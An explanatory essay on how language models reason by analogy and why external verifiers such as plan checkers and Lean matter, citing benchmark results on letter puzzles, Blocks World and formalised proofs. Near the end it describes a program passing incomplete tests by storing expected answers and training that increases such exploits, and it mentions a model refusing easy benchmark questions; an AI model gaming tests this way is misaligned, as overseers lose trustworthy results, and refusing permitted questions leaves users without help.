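On a task that no program can check, a model often has little to rely on except earlier cases that look similar. Reasoning by analogy means carrying a relation or a solution from a known case to a new one. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) review what psychologists know about how people do this. Every account includes retrieval, which brings a known case to mind, and mapping, which matches its parts to those of the new case by the roles they play. In the textbook comparison of an atom with the solar system, the electron matches a planet and the nucleus matches the sun, because the electron orbits the nucleus as a planet orbits the sun. Surface resemblance affects which cases people recall, even though they prefer analogies based on shared relations.

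Reasoning by analogy can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Valid deduction rules this out, so if all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, then copper must conduct electricity. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, use the example of a student who hears that current in a circuit is like water flowing through a pipe. The student can correctly infer that a narrower wire lets less current through. But water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas cutting a wire stops the current, so the student could reason from true beliefs about pipes to a false conclusion about a cut wire.

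### A puzzle with several good answers

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles about strings of letters to study analogy in a simple setting. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* gives an example. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk become under the same change? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer ijl. But "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example and gives ijd.

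The puzzle gets harder if the new string is xyz, because no letter follows z. Most of these answers come from *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013):

| Answer | A rule that produces it |
|---|---|
| xya | Replace the last letter with the next one, and go from z back to a |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| xyy | Replace the last letter with the next one, but turn back at the end of the alphabet |
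| xy | Replace the last letter with the next one, which doesn't exist, so leave a blank |
| wyz | Treat xyz as a mirror image of abc, and replace the first letter with the one before it |
| xyz | Replace every c with d (there are none) |

A list of these puzzles from Indiana University Bloomington adds the condition that the alphabet doesn't wrap around, which rules out xya but leaves the other answers. Few people think of wyz, though most find it the most satisfying answer once they have seen the options, which is a judgement of elegance. A program could check whether an answer follows a stated rule, but someone has to choose the rule first, and a single example doesn't settle which one.

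### A plan that worked last time

In other cases there is a right answer, but reasoning by analogy doesn't lead to it. Kambhampati's 2024 talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* includes a small Blocks World problem. A blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The player can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The stored solution has four steps.

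Now suppose the same goal comes up again, but this time a yellow block is sitting on the blue one.

| Step of the stored plan | What it requires | First case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift blue off orange | Nothing on blue, hand empty | Yes | No, yellow is on blue |
| Put blue on the table | Blue in hand | Yes | Never reached |
| Pick up orange | Nothing on orange, hand empty | Yes | Never reached |
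| Put orange on blue | Orange in hand, nothing on blue | Yes | Never reached |

The plan fails at its first step. Neither rereading it nor knowing that it worked before would reveal the problem, because the text is the same in both cases and never mentions a yellow block. The only way to find the failure is to compare each step's requirements with the new arrangement. This comparison is a deduction, because if every requirement holds when its step comes up, the plan must work. Moving the yellow block to the table first makes the rest of the plan valid again.

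An old plan may not work for a new problem, so case-based planning programs retrieve the most relevant one and then modify it to fit. Kambhampati compares a language model to such a program, except that the model makes up the "old" plan on demand from pieces of many others.

### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models produce all their answers by something roughly like analogy. A language model rebuilds likely text word by word instead of returning stored records exactly, as a database does, so it can blend many sources and may not reproduce any of them accurately. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval and uses it to explain why models come up with new combinations and why they make up facts.

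The strongest version of the argument holds even if the model's answers are good. A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, whatever the question, so it will start to answer a question that no algorithm can solve as readily as a trivial one. A conventional planning program takes longer on harder problems, and when it returns a plan, it has established that the plan works under the rules it was using. A language model's answer comes with no such proof, and this would be true even if every previous answer that anyone checked had been right.

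In his talk, Kambhampati illustrates the difference with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. In randomly generated problems, a solution nearly always exists when there are few conditions per variable and almost never when there are many, with a sharp change in between. He suggests that a system trained on huge numbers of these problems would sooner discover this pattern than a method for solving them. It would then answer most problems correctly without solving any of them.

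To test whether GPT-4 was planning or recalling, his group renamed the actions in Blocks World and kept the logic the same. "Pick up" became "attack", for example, and "unstack" became "feast". With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only 1 of the 600 renamed ones. With one worked example, it solved 206 ordinary problems and 26 renamed ones. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner. Five people each tried one renamed problem, with a $15 bonus for success, and all five succeeded.

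Those results are for a model from 2023, and Kambhampati was writing before reasoning models became common. A reasoning model usually writes more on harder problems, so difficulty can affect how much work it does before it answers. "Retrieval" also doesn't describe some later results well, since AI has solved open problems in mathematics whose answers were not in any earlier text. If combining known techniques into a new proof counts as retrieval, then calling a model's work retrieval no longer implies much about what the model can't do. But the point about certification still holds, because a new proof needs checking however the model found it.

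### A critique has the same weakness

Self-critique does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. Checking a sudoku takes far less work than solving it, which suggests that a model that can sometimes solve one should be able to check one. Kambhampati replies that this comparison applies to procedures. A program that checks a sudoku goes through every row, column and box. A model asked for a verdict produces text that resembles a verdict, and it may not have done the equivalent work.

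Kambhampati's group had language models critique their own answers to number puzzles, map-colouring problems and planning problems, where a program could grade both the answers and the critiques. Accuracy fell, and the models often rejected valid solutions. Kambhampati suggests that self-critique can look better on familiar tasks because the web contains many common mistakes in school maths along with their corrections, so a model can recall the correction as easily as the mistake.

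A model that overlooked the yellow block when it wrote the plan may overlook it again when it reviews the plan. It will do better if the review lists the position of every block after each step, because it is then actually trying to check the plan. Reasoning models often do this, which is one reason their accuracy is high. But the model writes the review the same way it wrote the plan, so the review can also contain mistakes, and so can a second review. Each review may make a right answer more likely, but none guarantees it. Kambhampati therefore wants a separate program to check the model's guesses, an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo.

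### GPT-3 and the altered alphabets

Hofstadter's letter puzzles became a test of whether language models reason by analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 students on puzzles with six kinds of change, such as moving one letter forward, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. GPT-3 beat the students' average and tended to do worse on the puzzles they found hard. It also did better than 40 students on grids of digits with a missing entry. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without training on them.

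A model that had only learned many alphabetical sequences could also do well on these puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore scrambled the alphabet and made some of the steps larger, and GPT-3's accuracy fell on most kinds of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, did this more systematically, giving people and models made-up alphabets, such as one with b and u swapped, and asking for the same six kinds of change. Other puzzles used a sequence of symbols instead of letters.

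Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The models could follow the instructions. GPT-4 was almost always right when asked which letter came next in a made-up alphabet.

An answer counted as right here only if it was the one Webb and colleagues had judged best, so some of the answers marked wrong were still reasonable analogies. Lewis and Mitchell went through a sample of the wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors followed some other rule that fitted the example, as ijd does above, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's.

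*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a longer study by the same two researchers, found a similar weakness in the digit grids. GPT-4 scored 81% when the missing entry was in the bottom right corner, as in the original test, but 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or people, so unfamiliar material didn't always lower scores sharply. People also did poorly on the most complicated letter puzzles, getting 26% right, compared with 20% for GPT-4.

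Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabets mostly tested counting. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at that. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. The test had only 120 puzzles, but it suggests that GPT-4 could often find the rule even when it failed to carry it out. Counting is a less convincing explanation for failures on the simplest puzzles, which need only the next letter.

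Smaller models also sometimes find a relation but fail to use it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested models on questions such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", and kept only those where the model knew both authors. Some failures occurred because the model's activations didn't represent the relation "author of". But when the researchers replaced the first pair with one from a question the model had answered correctly, its answer changed in at most 38% of cases. In many of the remaining cases, the model apparently had the relation available but didn't apply it to the new book. Similarly, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model always copied the unchanged last letter of a string correctly, but was right only 24% of the time on the letter it had to move back by one.

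### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet test to five newer models. Each model answered 1,200 puzzles, half using neighbouring letters of the scrambled alphabet and half using letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
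| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% on the harder half. GPT-5.4 scored far above them, and only GLM-5.3 scored below them. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier half at low effort, and it did better with more effort.

The other models failed mostly on a few kinds of puzzle. In one kind, the model has to replace a wrong letter in a string to restore the order. With letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst at sorting, with 30%. Even GPT-5.4 dropped to 93% when it had to extend a sequence.

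The critics had argued that models succeed only when a puzzle resembles their training text. That no longer describes GPT-5.4 on this test. However, the test uses only one scrambled alphabet, and the puzzles have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them. Publication alone can't be enough for a model to succeed, or the other four models would presumably have done better. Long, Xu and Parhi also caution that success on six kinds of puzzle doesn't establish a general ability to reason.

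### High reliability and a guarantee

GPT-5.4 made 5 mistakes on the 600 easier puzzles and 16 on the 600 harder ones. It produced all 1,200 answers in the same way, so someone without the answer key knows only that most of them are right and can't pick out the 21 mistakes.

Reliability is the share of answers that are right on some set of problems, whereas a guarantee covers every problem of a given kind, including ones nobody has tried. Even a perfect score wouldn't amount to a guarantee. If a model got all 1,200 puzzles right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.25%, and that estimate would apply only to puzzles like the ones in the test.

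For many purposes, 99% accuracy is good enough, and people who reason by analogy don't guarantee a right answer either. The lack of a guarantee matters most when a task needs many right answers in a row, as the Tower of Hanoi does. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 99.2% of the time has only about a 45% chance of solving 100 puzzles without a mistake. At 97.3%, the chance is about 6%.

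In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in the same family differ slightly in wording or detail. The researchers sampled six answers to each question and calculated the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, would all be right.

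This is a demanding measure. A model that gets a question right on five of six tries scores 83% on it by the usual measure. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four are right is one third.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%. Differences between models also grew. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

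Astra's mistakes clustered on a small number of questions. If they had been independent, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries. Sampling several answers and taking a vote could fix many of the occasional errors, but it would only repeat the consistent ones.

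These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and no analogy puzzles passed the quality checks for the final exam. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. Some models gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the researchers had changed the condition that made that answer correct.

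## What does an external verifier add?

An external verifier could identify mistakes like GPT-5.4's on the letter puzzles, although it doesn't make the model more reliable. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes how the LLM-Modulo design identifies such mistakes.

The Blocks World problem with the extra yellow block shows how external verification works. The prompt gives the position of every block and the goal, orange on blue. The model proposes the old four-step plan. A converter, which may itself be a language model, rewrites the plan in a formal notation for VAL, a program that checks plans. VAL simulates the plan, tracking the blocks itself, and finds that the first step is impossible because yellow is on blue. A controller adds this error to the prompt, and the model tries again. If the model now moves yellow to the table first, and every step is possible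 and the plan reaches the goal, VAL accepts the plan and the user receives it. If no plan passes within the allowed number of rounds, the user gets no plan.

The loop can include several critics. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether the timing works or the plan stays within its resources, and a plan must satisfy all of them. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models. People help write the rules for each kind of problem and clarify incomplete requests, but they don't prompt the model from round to round. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude such prompting to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

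If the hard critics are sound, every plan that leaves the loop is correct under the rules they apply, however unreliable the model is. But the loop can find a plan only if the model proposes a correct one. With VAL as critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a logistics task. When the researchers renamed the Blocks World actions, it solved only about 10%. VAL was just as sound there, but the model rarely proposed a correct plan.

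Kambhampati and colleagues grant that a conventional planner needs far less computation on problems it can handle. They designed the loop for requests that are hard to express in a planner's language, such as organising a trip. On one set of travel requests, the best prompting methods succeeded 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Automated critics raised that rate about sixfold within ten rounds, but most requests still failed.

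### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the combined system will solve the problem about 88% of the time and otherwise return nothing, even though the model alone is usually wrong.

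Many verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. If *p* is the chance that a try is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, then:

chance that an accepted answer is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If each try is right with probability *p* = 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 tries are right and 900 are wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* = 0.01 of the wrong ones accepts 109 answers, of which 100, or 92%, are right. With *f* = 0.05, it accepts 45 wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 69%.

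| Chance that one try is right | Chance of a right answer in 20 tries | Accepted answer is right, *f* = 0.01 | Accepted answer is right, *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 18% | 50% | 17% |

The same verifier is therefore much less reliable on hard problems, where nearly all the answers it checks are wrong. Extra tries raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. Only a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer (*f* = 0), avoids this problem.

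### GPT-4 with and without a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-critique with sound verification on four tasks that a program can check: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), Blocks World and its renamed version. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback.

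| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Most common of 15 answers | 15 fresh tries, sound verifier | Sound verifier that names the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 40% | 37% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 42% | 68% | 87% |
| Blocks World, renamed | 4% | 0% | 4% | 9% | 8% |

Self-critique hurt performance most in graph colouring. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. These error rates, 95.8% and 6.5%, add up to slightly more than 100%, so GPT-4 fails the condition for a useful check in Yu and colleagues' theorem. In the self-critique loop, it rejected good colourings and ended with worse ones. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

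Voting among the 15 answers barely helped either, because the right answer was seldom the most common one. A sound verifier can pick out the right answer even if it appears only once.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from a sound verifier and enough guesses, and that the content of the feedback contributed little. That fits the results on three of the four tasks. In Blocks World, however, GPT-4 reached 87% when the verifier identified the first error, compared with 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong, and 72% with 25 fresh tries. Feedback that identifies the failed step seems to help a model repair a plan.

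The results also show that GPT-4's tries were far from independent. If it had a 16% chance of correctly colouring each graph, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed 93% of the time, but the measured figure was 40%. The 16% is an average over some graphs that GPT-4 could often colour and others that it almost never could, and repeated tries help little with the second group.

GPT-4 critiqued its own work poorly, but it was not a reasoning model, so that result is out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no reason to expect useful critiques unless models also trained on "corrections data". Reasoning models have since trained on traces full of corrections, and they find planted mistakes far better than GPT-4 did. Checking their own work should therefore hurt their performance less. A sound external verifier still has an advantage, because even a good self-check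 can accept a wrong answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now has the most striking examples of this arrangement. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Translating a proof into Lean is called formalising it. The model can propose thousands of bad steps without harm, because the kernel rejects them.

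Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, while Claude's has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each of those theorems had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion, so a proof this long needs an external check even if its author is reliable.

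Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading his own effort to formalise the theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he notes that it was the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had a Lean version of the proof the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Here the verifier confirmed a new discovery, whereas the Fermat project checked a theorem that mathematicians already accepted.

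A third project exposed mistakes in accepted work. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced a checked proof of the classification that is 43.1 million lines long. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but another 34 were more noteworthy.

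The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians had relied on literature that contained the error, but the agents could not build on the faulty step in Lean.

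### What exactly has Lean checked?

Lean checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

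People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the code covered only *n* = 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would accept a proof of that much weaker claim.

The final statement of the Fermat formalisation is relatively easy to inspect because it takes a few lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts check. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports that the code proves Mathlib's version using only Lean's standard axioms. The statement of the classification is harder to inspect because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. When Buzzard wrote his post in November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.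 He considers the successful proof the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false.

Clear links between the code and the text it formalises make this inspection easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a checked version of a 7,500-page algebraic geometry reference in which every formal item points back to the original text, though people still have to compare the two.

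Text and code match less closely in the large collection of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later counted about 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. OpenAI has also withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

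Even when the statement is right, Lean accepting the code doesn't show that the prose proof published beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in its code, and Lean accepted it even though the prose proof was wrong.

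Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof's bound requires four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version requires five, so Lean checked a weaker lemma. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. There was a similar gap in the maze experiments, where a program could confirm a path even though the trace beside it was invalid.

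Lean proofs also have two practical limits. When Buzzard tried to check the Fermat code on his own machine, it ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Xena post also mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Lean is much closer to a sound verifier than any language model, but people wrote it and can make mistakes in it.

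### Models trained to verify

Most arguments exist only in ordinary prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier, a model trained to identify problems in written proofs and mark them. DeepSeek-AI had not used this kind of model in training R1-Zero. Models asked to find faults sometimes report ones that don't exist, so the training adds meta-verification, which checks whether the reported problems are real. The model that writes proofs is then rewarded for finding and fixing problems in its own work before it submits a final version.

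As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to grade. The developers therefore use more computation on verification to label the difficult proofs automatically, then use those labels to improve the verifier. This extends reinforcement learning to problems that have no short final answer to compare, and the method did well on competition mathematics. But if the verifier consistently overlooks one kind of gap, its labels may teach the next version to overlook it too, a risk that Lean avoids.

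A trained verifier can also work alongside a fixed rule. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a hybrid for maths in which a program first compares each answer with the known solution. A small model then judges only the answers the program didn't accept, which might include correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the model's errors can affect only those answers.

None of these trained models is sound, so the selection formula applies to them, and *f* matters most on hard problems. A developer can estimate *f* by giving the verifier answers known to be wrong. These answers should come from the model that the verifier will check, because planted errors are easier to catch and would make the verifier look better than it is.

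### When is a check independent enough?

Two verifiers that each accept 5% of wrong answers would together accept only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent. If they always missed the same errors, they would still accept 5%, and the second verifier would add nothing. A verifier's value depends on how often it accepts the particular wrong answers that the model produces.

Starting a new conversation gives a model some distance from its own text. That kind of distance helped the ordinary models in Tsui's tests, but models still missed most of the errors they had earlier left uncorrected. A new conversation also leaves the gaps in a model's knowledge unchanged. A different model may have different gaps, although two models trained on similar text can share many mistakes.

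A check is more clearly independent when its verdict depends on something the model can't simply write. Regardless of what the trace says, a program runs or crashes, and VAL finds that one block is on top of another. By this standard, a reasoning model that runs a test and reads the result has used an external verifier, even though the model decided to run the test.

Parts of such a check can still come from the model. In the travel study, language models wrote some of the programs used as hard critics. A model that misunderstood the budget rule could write a plan that breaks it and a critic that allows it. The same problem can arise when one model writes both a Lean proof and the statement to be proved. Kambhampati and colleagues have a person approve the rules once for each kind of problem, which takes far less work than approving every plan. A person who reads the formal statement of a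 theorem does a similar job.

### Incomplete tests and questions without a checker

Programmers often lack a full formal statement of what their code should do, so they rely on tests. Suppose a function must return the largest number in a list, and the tests are these:

| List | Expected result | Function that starts from 0 and keeps any larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
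| 1, 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −4, −2 (not in the tests) | −2 | 0 |

The faulty function passes all three tests despite an accidental bug. A program that exploited the tests by storing only the three expected answers, without comparing anything, would pass too. Both would produce the same test results as a correct function.

Such gaps do more harm when a system keeps sampling and returns the first program that passes, because on a hard problem exploits may be much more common than real solutions. With *p* at 0.1% and *f* at 1%, only 9% of accepted programs would be right. Training can also raise *f*, since a model rewarded for passing the tests will produce more of whatever passes them, including exploits. Hidden tests and new test cases make exploits harder to find, but they still cover a limited set of inputs.

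A program can check many answers only in part. For a trip plan, it can confirm that the total is within budget and that no two bookings overlap, but it can't establish in advance that the traveller will enjoy the trip. For that, the user has to rely on a language model's opinion or their own. Kambhampati and colleagues compare such verdicts from programs to the "no objection" certificates in space mission planning, where each reviewer clears a plan from one point of view. A plan can get every certificate and still be poor for a reason that no reviewer covers.
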